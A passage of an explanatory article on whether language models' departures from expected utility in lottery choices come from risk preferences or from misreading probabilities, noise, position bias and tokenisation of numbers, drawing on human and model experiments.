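# Do language models break expected utility because of their preferences or because they misread and miscalculate probabilities?

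## Lotteries, expected utility and how a model's choices are tested

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice when outcomes are uncertain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in the 1940s, and economists have since used it to describe both how people should choose and how they do. Experiments since the 1950s, however, have shown that people depart from it in regular ways. Researchers have more recently given large language models similar choices, and many of the models have departed from it too. It is harder to establish why. A model may have something like an attitude to risk, or it may have misread a percentage, multiplied incorrectly or favoured whichever option came first.

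The questions are about lotteries, which are options that pay stated amounts with stated probabilities. Suppose a chooser can have either an 80% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, or a sure $70. The expected value (EV) of a lottery is the sum of each payoff times its probability. For the gamble, this is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = $80, which is $10 more than the sure amount. Expected utility (EU) is the same sum with each payoff replaced by its utility, a number for how much the chooser values it. If utility rises in a straight line with money, the comparison is still 80 to 70 and the chooser gambles. If utility is the square root of the amount, so that each further dollar adds a little less utility, the gamble's expected utility is 0.8 × √100 = 8.00 and the sure amount's is √70 ≈ 8.37, so the chooser takes the $70. Neither choice is a mistake, because each maximizes expected utility for that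 chooser.

The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that a chooser values as much as the lottery. It is $80 for the straight-line chooser and, because √64 = 8, $64 for the square-root chooser. The $16 difference between $64 and the expected value is how much the square-root chooser would give up to avoid the risk. A single choice gives only a rough measure of this risk aversion. If utility has the form x^r, taking the sure $70 shows only that r is below about 0.63, and taking the gamble shows only that it is above.

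### What expected utility allows and what it rules out

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. Completeness means that, of any two options, the chooser prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if the chooser ranks B between A and C, it finds some lottery over A and C exactly as good as B. Independence means that combining each of two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of the two the chooser prefers.

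Most of the restrictions that expected utility places on choices come from the independence axiom, which is also the axiom people violate most readily. If a coin toss cancels both options half the time, the earlier choice between a sure $70 and an 80% chance of $100 becomes a choice between a 50% chance of $70 and a 40% chance of $100. This halves both expected utilities, so an EU maximiser who took the sure $70 must take the 50% chance of $70, whatever the shape of the utility function. Switching to the $100 gamble violates independence.

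Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, tested independence on 156 money managers, using bets on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, one bet paid $25,000 whatever the index did. The other paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. The second problem used the same bets, except that both paid nothing if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points. Within each problem, the two bets paid the same amount in that case, so by independence that amount should not have affected the choice. In the first problem 68% chose the safe bet, in the second 77% chose the riskier one, and 53% of the managers made both choices, a combination that no utility function for money can produce.

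Another rule is that a chooser should not take a dominated option, one that is no better than another option in any respect and worse in at least one. For example, an 80% chance of $90 is dominated by an 80% chance of $100. The $90 option has lower expected utility under any utility function that rises with money, so a chooser who takes it has misread, miscalculated, answered at random or wants less money. Dominated options are useful to experimenters because a single choice of one is evidence of an error, while almost every other violation takes at least two choices to establish.

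Risk aversion is consistent with expected utility, although discussions of language models often confuse it with a violation. An agent can prefer $70 to a gamble worth $80 on average and still maximise expected utility. Choices violate expected utility when no single utility function fits them all. This distinction affects how to read published results. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with an idealised chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. Among the leading commercial models, those trained to work through a problem before answering (reasoning models) matched this chooser closely, with correlations from 0.86 to 1, while those trained mainly to reply directly (conversational models) correlated below 0.5. A low correlation could reflect risk aversion, so it is evidence of error only when combined with other findings. In this study, the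 conversational models' choices also changed with the order of the options.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four challenges to the claim that expected utility covers all rational preferences. Some philosophers hold that a person may reasonably care about how spread out the outcomes are, as well as about the utility of each one. So a violation that remains after every check for error may reflect a preference, and perhaps a reasonable one.

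### Probability weighting and the fourfold pattern

Probability weighting means treating a stated probability p as if it were a different number w(p) when valuing a lottery. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curve w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ) to the choices of 25 graduate students and found a median γ of 0.61 for gains; at γ = 1, w(p) = p. With γ at 0.61, the curve overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones, so 5% counts as about 13% and 80% as about 61%. A chooser with straight-line utility and these weights values the 80% chance of $100 at about $61 and takes the sure $70. The square-root chooser makes the same choice, and so does someone who misreads the 80% as 61%.

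The three differ at other probabilities, where human choices show the fourfold pattern: risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, risk aversion for likely gains and unlikely losses. Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, give the median figures from the 1992 experiment. People valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, above its expected value of $5, and a 95% chance at $78, below its expected value of $95. They valued a 5% chance of losing $100 at −$8 and a 95% chance at −$84. The full pattern held for 22 of the 25 students. The square-root chooser would pay 25 cents for the 5% chance of winning $100. A utility function that curves one way and then the other could explain a particular pair of figures, but the pattern appears over a wide range of payoffs, and Tversky and Wakker conclude that the utility of money cannot explain it.

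### How researchers put the question to a model

The most common method is forced choice, in which the prompt gives two labelled options and tells the model to reply with only a label. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used this method to ask 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, drawing on 500 described outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot. It presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, because a model that tends to answer "A" would otherwise seem to prefer whichever outcome had that label. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X). *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting. These results suggest that the models' preferences are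 largely transitive, but they provide little evidence about risk, because a model can rank sure outcomes consistently and still mishandle the probabilities in a lottery.

A single answer is also weak evidence, because a model's output usually involves chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. Near zero, the model almost always gives its top-scoring answer, and at higher values it gives other answers more often. Researchers therefore repeat the question and record the share of each answer. Ge and colleagues asked 10 times at temperature 1 and found that asking 50 times changed little. To estimate a utility function from such shares, *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) uses a standard rule in which the probability of taking the risky option is 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is that option's advantage in expected utility and β is how sharply the chooser responds to it.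 For the straight-line chooser in the example, Δ is 10. If β is 0.1, the chooser gambles about 73% of the time, and if β is 1, practically always. The taste for risk is the same in both cases. Only the choice noise differs, meaning how much the answer varies when the same question is repeated.

With open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, researchers can read the probabilities directly instead of repeating the question. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a score, the logit, for every possible token. At temperature 1, the odds of "A" over "B" are e raised to the difference between their logits, so a difference of 2 means odds of roughly 7 to 1. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this rule has the same form as the random utility model, in which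 economists add a random shock to each option's utility and assume the chooser picks the option with the highest total. They treat the logits as the utilities, and for closed models they estimated the same quantities from repeated answers. The options were investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. All twelve models they tested came out risk averse.

The mathematical identity is sound, but it holds for any next word a model might write, including the answer to a spelling question. Whether the logits track the value of a portfolio therefore has to be tested, as Buchanan and Foster recognise, and their results are mixed. The models almost never picked a dominated portfolio, and their order of preference mostly held. But moving a portfolio to another place in the list could change the value the model seemed to attach to it, and adding a third, dominated portfolio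 could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. A one-token answer also leaves no room for written working, and Buchanan and Foster liken it to fast, intuitive judgement in people.

Certainty equivalents tell us more than single choices because they measure the strength of an attitude to risk. An experimenter can ask the chooser to name the amount, but Tversky and Kahneman preferred to infer it from choices. A computer offered each lottery against seven sure sums, then against seven more in the narrower range where the subject had switched, and took the midpoint. It also rejected inconsistent answers, such as accepting a sum lower than one already refused, and showed the problem again.

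*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) used a list of this kind to test language models. The lottery offered a 50% chance of 20 units of an invented currency, an expected value of 10. The sure amounts ran from 5 to 15, and each model faced each choice 50 times. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure amounts to risk neutrality, since a risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount when it equals the lottery's expected value switches between 9 and 10.

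They also varied things that should not matter, such as the wording, the order and whether the eleven choices came together or separately. For three of the four leading models in that comparison the certainty equivalent barely moved. For Claude Opus 5 it shifted by up to 1.46 units depending on whether the choices came together. (The accompanying text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but the measure is a spread, so its larger numbers mean the opposite.)

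A choice list that uses only one probability can't show whether risk aversion comes from the utility function or from how the model weights probabilities. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent of 7.57 fits a chooser with utility x^0.71 and accurate probabilities equally as well as one with linear utility who treats 50% as 38%. Only the first is consistent with expected utility. Telling them apart requires certainty equivalents at several probabilities, and Mikaelson and colleagues name the restriction to even odds as a limitation of their design. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) varied the probabilities and fitted a weighting curve to the small open model Qwen3-4B. With the model's reasoning mode on, both the weighting curve and the utility function were close to straight lines.

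Any such result should be reported with the reasoning mode, because the same model can choose differently on the same lottery depending on whether the researcher demands only the answer, asks for a sentence of justification, asks for the mathematics, or lets the model work through the problem by default. Several current models no longer allow default reasoning to be switched off, so Mikaelson and colleagues had to drop the comparison between reasoning on and off for the newest ones.

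### Four steps in a choice

To answer correctly, however the question is put, the chooser has to read the numbers, combine them into a value for each option, compare the values, and give the matching answer. Tversky and Kahneman made a similar division, separating framing, in which a person forms a picture of the options, from valuation. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), a test of economic reasoning in language models, breaks rational choice into 64 elements and maps which depend on which. An examiner who sees a model fail to maximise expected utility can then check whether it can compute an expectation at all.

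A model can go wrong at each step with the $100 gamble. It may misread 80% as 8%, or miss the clause about winning nothing. It may read everything correctly but get 0.8 × 100 wrong, or skip the multiplication and choose the larger prize. It may calculate the expected values as $80 and $70 and still prefer the $70 because it is certain. Or it may choose the gamble but print the other option's label, perhaps out of a habit of answering "A". Most of these errors can lead to the sure $70. The square-root chooser also picks the $70, but because of risk aversion, which expected utility allows.

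A taste of that kind enters at the second step, where utilities replace dollars. A real disposition to overweight small chances would enter there too, but errors can enter at any of the four steps. The final choice seldom shows where a violation arose, so experimenters have to isolate the steps by asking the model to repeat the probability, giving it the finished calculation, swapping the labels, or replacing the lottery with a deterministic mirror, a task with the same numbers and layout that pays the expected value for certain.

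The four steps describe what the task requires, not how a network processes it. A model that answers in a single token may do nothing that resembles multiplication. But if it chooses an 80% chance of $90 over an 80% chance of $100, it has made an error at one of the four steps, and no utility function that increases with money can explain that choice.

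## How reading errors and random choice imitate a preference

Misreading probabilities is the error that can look most like a preference. Suppose an agent is risk-neutral, with utility linear in money. It multiplies correctly and always picks the option it values more, but it reads every probability as closer to 50% than it is. We can model this error by multiplying the log-odds of each probability, log(p / (1 − p)), by 0.6. Log-odds are zero at 50%, so this pulls each probability towards 50%.

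A 5% chance has odds of 1 to 19 and log-odds of −2.94. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −1.77, the log-odds of 14.6%, so the agent reads 5% as 14.6%. In the same way, it reads 95% as 85.4%. It therefore values a 5% chance of $100 at $14.60, well above the expected value, and a 95% chance at $85.40, well below it. The signs reverse with losses. The agent would pay up to $14.60 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, although that risk costs $5 on average, and it would refuse to pay $90 to avoid a 95% chance of the same loss. These choices show the whole fourfold pattern, and the agent's values are not far from the human medians of $14, $78, −$8 and −$84. The agent also reads an 80% chance as 69.7%, so it values the $100 gamble at $69.67 and takes the sure $70.

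The agent reads p as p^0.6 / (p^0.6 + (1 − p)^0.6), which is Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve with a simpler denominator. Another agent could read every number correctly and use this formula as its weighting function. Both agents would give the same certainty equivalent for every such lottery and make the same choice between any two of them, so an observer could not tell them apart from any number of choices. If an agent both misreads and weights probabilities, its choices depend only on the combined effect. Distinguishing misreading from weighting therefore requires another kind of evidence, such as the agent's answer when asked to repeat the probability.

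This error can come from making the best use of a noisy signal. Suppose a reader gets only a noisy impression of each probability and knows that the probabilities in such questions centre on 50%. Its best guess lies between the impression and 50%. If the noise and the true values both follow normal distributions on the log-odds scale, the best guess multiplies the log-odds of the impression by a constant factor, which is 0.6 when the variance of the noise is two-thirds that of the true values. The reader makes this error without any liking for long shots.

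Careless answering can produce nearly the same numbers. Suppose a chooser names the correct expected value four times in five and otherwise names a random amount between $0 and $100. Its average answer is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = $14 for the 5% chance and 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = $86 for the 95% chance. The random answers pull both averages towards the middle because no answer can be below $0 or above $100. The median answers are still $5 and $95, so reporting medians guards against occasional random answers, while averaging a model's repeated answers does not.

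### Random error and the independence axiom

Noise can also imitate a violation of the independence axiom. The standard test has two questions. The first offers a choice between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. The second divides both probabilities by four, giving a choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. An EU maximiser who takes the $3,000 option in one question must take it in the other. Choosing the sure $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000 is the common ratio effect, a form of the paradox that Maurice Allais described in 1953.

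A hypothetical agent obeys expected utility except for noise. Its utility is x^0.7, and it chooses by the logistic rule with a precision of 0.3. The sure $3,000 has a utility of 271.6 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 332.2 = 265.8, so the sure sum leads by 5.85. Multiplying the lead by 0.3 gives 1.75, which means the agent takes the sure sum about 85% of the time. In the quarter-scale question, both expected utilities are a quarter as large, so the lead falls to 1.46. The noise is unchanged, so the agent picks the safer option only about 61% of the time.

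If the two choices are independent, as they are when a language model answers each question in a fresh session, the apparent violation occurs with probability 0.85 × 0.39, about 33%. The reverse switch, from the gamble to the safer option, occurs about 9% of the time. An experimenter would see nearly four switches in the Allais direction for every reverse switch and could easily mistake the imbalance for a systematic preference.

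Which switch is more common depends on the amounts the experimenter picked. If the sure sum is $2,800 instead of $3,000, the same agent leans towards the gamble, and scaling down the probabilities moves its choices back towards 50%. The Allais switch then appears about 7% of the time and the reverse switch about 33%.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, point out that this bias depends on modelling noise as a random error added to each option's expected utility. In another model, the agent draws a new utility function each time it answers and then maximises expected utility without error. Scaling both probabilities down by the same factor does not change which option is better under any of these utility functions, so the agent picks the safer option equally often in both questions. The agent can still switch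 between questions because its utility function can change, but it switches equally often in each direction.

They prefer the account in which tastes vary, partly because additive error can lead an agent to take dominated options. In the example, an agent with utility x^0.7 and a precision of 0.3 picks an 80% chance of $90 over an 80% chance of $100 about 39% of the time. Language models almost never do this. Yet temperature adds this additive kind of noise to a model's answers, because it acts on the logits, the scores for each possible answer. If those scores rise in proportion to expected utility, the biased test is biased for language models too.

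### Valuations and majorities

One remedy is to ask for values instead of choices. The agent names the sure sum that it finds exactly as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then the prize that makes a 25% chance exactly as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. The second question divides both probabilities by four, which makes no difference under expected utility, so both answers should be the same ($2,908 for the agent with utility x^0.7). If noise adds errors that average zero in dollars, the difference between the answers still averages zero. Noise does bias choices, because it moves the proportion choosing each option towards a half. A choice also shows only whether the agent values a gamble above or below the alternative, while a valuation shows by how much.

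McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues made this argument in 2024. In their own valuation experiments they found little sign of a common ratio effect in aggregate, although individuals differed widely. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that errors which average zero in utility don't average zero in dollars. Because the utility curve flattens, an error upwards adds more dollars than an equal error downwards removes, so the average valuation is too high. It is inflated more in the quarter-scale question, where the same error is applied to utilities a quarter of the size. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also prove that, under McGranaghan and colleagues' broader assumptions about noise, almost any pair of average valuations is compatible with expected utility.

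How much this matters depends on the noise. For the agent above, the average valuation exceeds $2,908 by about 50 cents in the full-scale question and about $7 in the quarter-scale question, a gap that few experiments could detect. But the gap grows with the square of the noise, so an agent three times as noisy would show a gap of about $64.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose keeping the choices but counting a violation of expected utility only when the option an agent picks more than half the time differs between the two questions. The noisy agent passes this test because it picks the $3,000 option 85% of the time in one question and 61% in the other. They show that the majority test has no bias against expected utility under a wide range of noise models, including the additive one. The usual test finds the common ratio effect in 78% of 143 earlier experiments on people, while the majority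 test finds it in 41% and the reverse effect in 7%. In the data of McGranaghan and colleagues, the majority test finds each effect 10% of the time. Earlier experiments mostly used a narrow range of amounts and probabilities where the common ratio effect is strong. Noise therefore accounts for part of the human evidence against expected utility, but a substantial part remains.

The majority test needs many repetitions. If a model's true rate of choosing the safer option is 61%, fewer than five of ten answers will favor it about 15% of the time, which would look like a reversal. With fifty answers, the risk of a false reversal falls below 5%. With an open model, an experimenter can read the difference between the logits directly and needs no repetitions.

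### Position and labels

The majority test also assumes that noise favours neither option, which is reasonable for people but often false for language models. Many models favour an option because of its position in the list or its label. Suppose a model values the lotteries exactly as the noisy agent does but adds 0.59 to the logit of whichever option comes first, and the riskier option comes first in both questions. The lead of the sure $3,000 falls from 1.75 to 1.16, and the model chooses it 76% of the time. In the quarter-scale question, the safer option's lead of 0.44 becomes a deficit of 0.15, and the model chooses it only 46% of the time, so the majority choice is now the riskier option. Lowering the temperature makes the problem worse, because near zero the model always takes the sure $3,000 in the first question and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. It then violates independence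 every time, even though its valuations obey expected utility.

Buchanan and Foster estimated a position bias of 0.59 for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, as part of their consistency tests on portfolios. The questions contained no probabilities, so these results concern how the models value portfolios and give answers, and don't show how they read percentages.

All twelve models passed two tests. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability. When a portfolio changed gradually from worse to better than a reference, every model's preference switched. Most models also scored above 0.95 on a test for cycles among triples of portfolios, where 1 means no cycles. The lowest score was 0.857, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

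The models did badly when the researchers changed something irrelevant. In one test both labels described the same portfolio, so a consistent chooser would split its answers evenly. An even split scores 1 and a model that always gives the same label scores 0. Ten of the twelve scored below 0.3, and seven of those scored below 0.02. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to even-handedness with 0.836, which corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42. In the other test the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the originals. It should have left the odds between those two unchanged. Scores ran from 0.920 down to 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4, a value that corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold shift in the odds. (Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is a different requirement from the independence axiom of expected utility.)

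Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that position bias affects choices between different portfolios, although their main text treats it as economically harmless on the ground that it appears only when the portfolios are identical. For the seven open models, they presented each pair in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same place in the list both times, so that position settled the answer. This happened in none of 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better, in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were about equally attractive by the fitted utility. Questions about risk attitude and independence belong to the last two groups. A test of independence has to use options close to indifference, or no one would switch, and position has the most influence on those choices.

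Dividing the estimated bias by the effect of one extra percentage point of expected return converts it into units of return. By this measure, being listed first had the same effect on choices as about 2.2 extra points a year for Qwen3 14B, 3.6 for Llama 3.1 70B and 4.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest bias, even though it came closest to an even split between identical portfolios, because its logits respond so weakly to returns. The bias also depends on the questions. Qwen3 8B favoured first place by about 1 point in one set of menus and disfavoured it by about 2 points in a random set.

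Asking for written reasoning did not reduce the bias. Buchanan and Foster told four of the open models to explain themselves before answering, and the bias rose from 4.5 to 14.4 points of return in Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.9 to 8.2 in Gemma 2 9B. All twelve models in the study were conversational. The order of the options barely affected the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested, so asking for an explanation seems to be a poor substitute for training in reasoning.

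The remedy is to ask every question twice with the options swapped. The bias adds to the first option's logit in both versions, while the difference in value changes sign, so half the difference between the two logit gaps leaves only the difference in value. In the example with the bias of 0.59, averaging the model's answers over both orders gives the safer option 84% in the full-scale question and 60% in the quarter-scale one, and the false violation disappears. The correction works even if the bias varies between questions, provided that it is the same in both orders of each question. Correcting a whole data set for its average bias would be less reliable, since the estimates for Qwen3 8B changed sign with the choice of menus.

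### Estimating preference and error together

Instead of removing each error by design, a researcher can include it in the statistical model and estimate it alongside the preference. A simple version for two options is

P(first option) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + e^(−(b + βΔ))).

Here Δ is the first option's advantage in expected utility, β is the precision, b is the position bias, and ε is the lapse rate, the share of answers given without regard to the question. The researcher searches for the values that make the observed answers most probable.

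Each kind of error affects choices differently. Low precision causes mistakes mainly when the options are close in value, and fewer as the gap widens. With ε at 10%, lapses alone make the chooser pick the worse of two options 5% of the time, however bad it is, which is why experimenters include dominated options. Position bias changes direction when the options swap places. If the analysis omits one of these errors, its estimates of the other terms are distorted. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) give this as their reason for modelling choice errors explicitly in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They studied games about shared resources and public goods, not lotteries. They estimated how much a model cared about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, together with its precision, its lapses,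 its tendency to repeat its last move and its failures to plan ahead. This approach predicted held-out choices better than a version that assumed optimal planning, and a fit from one game had some power to predict choices in the others.

Testing whether a parameter fitted in one task predicts behaviour in another is a useful check, because there is no reason to expect a parameter that only reflects errors in the first task to do so. Similarly, a utility function fitted to lottery choices at some probabilities should predict choices at others.

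Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate the utility function and the size of the random error together without assuming a formula such as x^r. They require only that utility rises with money, never gets steeper and has a limited slope, and they tested the method on a simulated chooser. They cite evidence that consistency in risky choices is only about 75–85% on average, so some allowance for error is clearly necessary. But their method assumes that the chooser uses the stated probabilities. If the chooser misreads them, the mistake can only affect the estimated utility curve or error term. The requirement that utility never gets steeper also rules out risk seeking in advance.

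Even a model with the right terms may not separate their effects if the questions are too few or too similar. The noisy agent's 85% and 61% fit utility x^0.7 with a precision of 0.3, but utility x^0.5 with a precision of 0.42 predicts the same percentages. The quarter-scale question doesn't help distinguish the two, because it divides the advantage by four whatever the utility function is. A question with a sure $2,700 would, because the x^0.7 chooser values the gamble at $2,908 and would choose it more often, while the x^0.5 chooser values it at $2,560 and would choose the sure sum more often.

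Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, examined a harder case, where the chooser has to form its own probabilities. On simulated choices, he could recover the precision well, but beliefs and utilities were harder to recover. An option's value is a sum of products of the two, so a stronger belief in a good outcome can offset a lower utility for it, and many combinations fit the data about equally well. In theory, adding lotteries with stated probabilities separates beliefs from utilities, but with the same total number of choices, it narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1%. Helzner then tested whether raising the temperature lowered the precision of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving each model insurance claims to sort and bets on urns of uncertain composition. He found a clear pattern in two of the four combinations of model and task.

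The same problem appears in real data from Ge and colleagues. They fitted their human and model choices to prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account, which combines a utility curve, weighted probabilities and an extra sensitivity to losses. Utility was x^σ and the weighting curve had the exponent γ, with a value of 1 meaning no distortion in either. One version used a single precision β for all questions and multiplied every loss by a factor λ. The version they prefer dropped λ and let the precision differ between gains and losses. For the same human answers, the first version gave σ = 0.04 and γ = 0.13, and the second gave σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.79. An 80% chance counts as about 1% when γ is 0.13 and about 73% when γ is 0.79.

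| Chooser | σ and γ with one precision and a loss factor | σ and γ with separate precisions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.04 and 0.13 | 0.87 and 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.33 and 1.16 | 0.87 and 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.51 and 1.30 | 0.79 and 2.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.92 and 0.83 | 0.89 and 0.80 |

Both versions fit the human data with the same average squared error, 0.004. Ge and colleagues trace the instability to λ and β. When every payoff in a question is a loss, λ multiplies the value of both options. The choice then depends on λ and β only through their product, so we cannot tell from the loss questions alone which of the two is large.

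In the questions with stated probabilities, every lottery contained only gains or only losses. For such lotteries the two versions are the same model in different notation, with β as the precision for gains and β × λ as the precision for losses. The human fit with β = 0.49 and λ = 66 corresponds to precisions of 0.49 and about 32, which the second version could also have reached. The search instead returned 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses, which makes choices about losses essentially random. So two very different accounts of the same people fit about equally well, one with extreme tastes and the other with mild tastes and erratic answers about losses.

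The stated-probability questions used only three pairs of lotteries, each posed once as gains and once as losses: a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96, an 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500, and a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4. These questions constrain the parameters only weakly, as the GPT-5.1 estimates show. GPT-5.1 chose almost exactly as someone maximizing expected value would, and both sets of estimates reported for it rank all three pairs by expected value. The data therefore cannot decide between σ = 1.33, which by itself would mean risk seeking, and σ = 0.87, which would mean risk aversion. The 95% interval for GPT-5.1, 1.28 to 1.35, excludes the 0.87 estimate it is reported with. The interval for the human σ runs from 0.32 to 3.59. Ge and colleagues advise reading the parameters cautiously, and their division between reasoning and conversational models comes from the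 raw choices, not the parameters.

Buchanan and Foster's estimates suggest that more questions help. They chose several hundred pairs of portfolios so that return and risk varied as independently as possible. They then retrained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a known utility function and checked whether their method could recover it from new questions. It came close, estimating risk aversion at 0.000087 when the target was 0.0001 and at 0.00456 when the target was 0.0045. They report that both targets lie within the 95% intervals, but each is more than three standard errors from its estimate. The misses are still small in practical terms. The conditions were favourable, because the retraining used a utility function of exactly the form that the method assumes and included penalties for position bias.

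Without retraining, the same model had an estimated risk aversion of 0.0091 with the standard prompt and 0.0002, close to risk neutrality, when the same portfolios were presented in a compact layout. The fitted equation explained 89% of the variation in the logit gaps in both cases. A good fit to one set of answers is therefore weak evidence that the model has a preference independent of the prompt.

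None of these methods has a separate term for misreading a stated probability, and adding one would not help, because it would have the same effect as the weighting curve. The procedure of Ge and colleagues would fit a γ below 1 to the agent that shrinks log-odds by 0.6, so its reading error would appear as a tendency to overweight long shots.

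## How well models read and compare the numbers in a lottery

Misreading and probability weighting can lead to the same choices, so evidence about reading has to come from tests that involve no choice. Several benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) measure how well language models handle numbers outside word problems. Scores range from perfect to barely above guessing, and only some of the questions resemble anything in a lottery.

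### How a number enters a model

Before a language model processes a number, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, so the model works on pieces of text rather than on a quantity. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, builds its vocabulary by merging the strings that most often occur side by side in a large body of text. A common string therefore ends up as one token and a rare one as several, whatever the place value of the digits. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, gives the example of 12345, which could be a single token if it is frequent enough, while 12346 is split into 123 and 46.

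Many newer tokenisers split digits by a fixed rule instead. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 split numbers irregularly, Llama 2 gave each digit its own token, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 group digits from the left in threes, with any remainder in a shorter last token. Grouping by threes gives every whole number from 0 to 999 a single token, including the number in any whole percentage. The first tokens of longer numbers can still be misleading. 10000 becomes 100 and 00, while 9000 becomes 900 and 0, so a model that compared only the first tokens would judge 9000 to be the larger payoff. Commas remove this problem because they end the run of digits, so 10,000 starts with 10 and 9,000 starts with 9.

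The best-known error models make in comparing numbers involves decimals. Tokenisers typically split 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, and 9.9 into 9, a point and 9. The last tokens stand for eleven hundredths and nine tenths, but a model that treats them as whole numbers will judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.9.

Ni blames tokenisation for this error, but training matters at least as much. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested small networks trained from scratch to pick the largest or smallest number in a list. Their accuracy was 99.7% with multi-digit tokens and 100% with one token per digit. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on number tasks without changing its tokeniser, after which it matched or beat GPT-4o at picking the larger of two numbers. The prompt may matter too. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*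 (2025) investigates why Llama 3.1 8B puts 9.11 above 9.8, starting from the hypothesis that the error depends on the prompt's format. If so, tokenisation can't be the whole explanation, since the digits are the same in every format.

### What a misordered decimal does to a choice

Suppose a model has to choose between a 0.9 chance of $100 and a 0.11 chance of $100, and it reads 0.11 as larger than 0.9 because 11 is larger than 9. It takes the 0.11 chance, which is worth $11 on average instead of $90. That option is dominated, so the experimenter can easily see the error. If the 0.11 chance pays $500 instead, its expected value is $55, still below $90, and the same misreading looks like a strong taste for long shots.

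A reader of this kind treats the digits after the decimal point as a whole number, so it judges the longer decimal to be larger as long as no zero comes straight after the point. (It reads 0.05 as 5, so it ranks 0.05 correctly below 0.9 but wrongly above 0.3.) It ranks 0.25 above 0.2, which is right by luck, and above 0.5, which is wrong. In most lottery questions the smaller probability comes with the larger prize, so mistaking it for the larger probability pushes choices towards the riskier option. With losses, the same error pushes choices towards the safer option. Between a 0.9 chance of losing $10 and a 0.11 chance of losing $80, the reader sees the first as both less likely and less costly. It accepts an average loss of $9.00 to avoid one of $8.80, as a risk-averse chooser might.

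These errors reproduce risk seeking for unlikely gains and risk aversion for unlikely losses, which are half of the fourfold pattern. They can't easily reproduce the other half, which typically appears when people choose between a likely outcome and a sure one. For example, a choice between $70 and an 80% chance of $100 contains only one probability, so a model can't rank two probabilities wrongly.

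If a model compares decimals by reading the digits after the point as whole numbers, whether its error imitates the common ratio effect depends on the probabilities used. In the standard version, the second question offers a 0.25 chance of $3,000 or a 0.2 chance of $4,000, and the model ranks these probabilities correctly because 25 is more than 2. If it also exaggerates the gap between them, it leans towards the safer option, which works against the effect. The error can imitate the effect if the first question instead offers a sure $3,000 or a 0.5 chance of $7,000, and the second halves both probabilities. A model that maximizes the expected square root of the payoff takes the sure $3,000 (54.8 against 41.8) and should then take the 0.5 chance of $3,000. If it ranks 0.25 above 0.5, it takes the 0.25 chance of $7,000 instead, and an experimenter records a violation of independence caused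 entirely by misreading. Writing 0.50 would probably prevent this, because both decimals would then have two digits.

### The benchmarks of 2024

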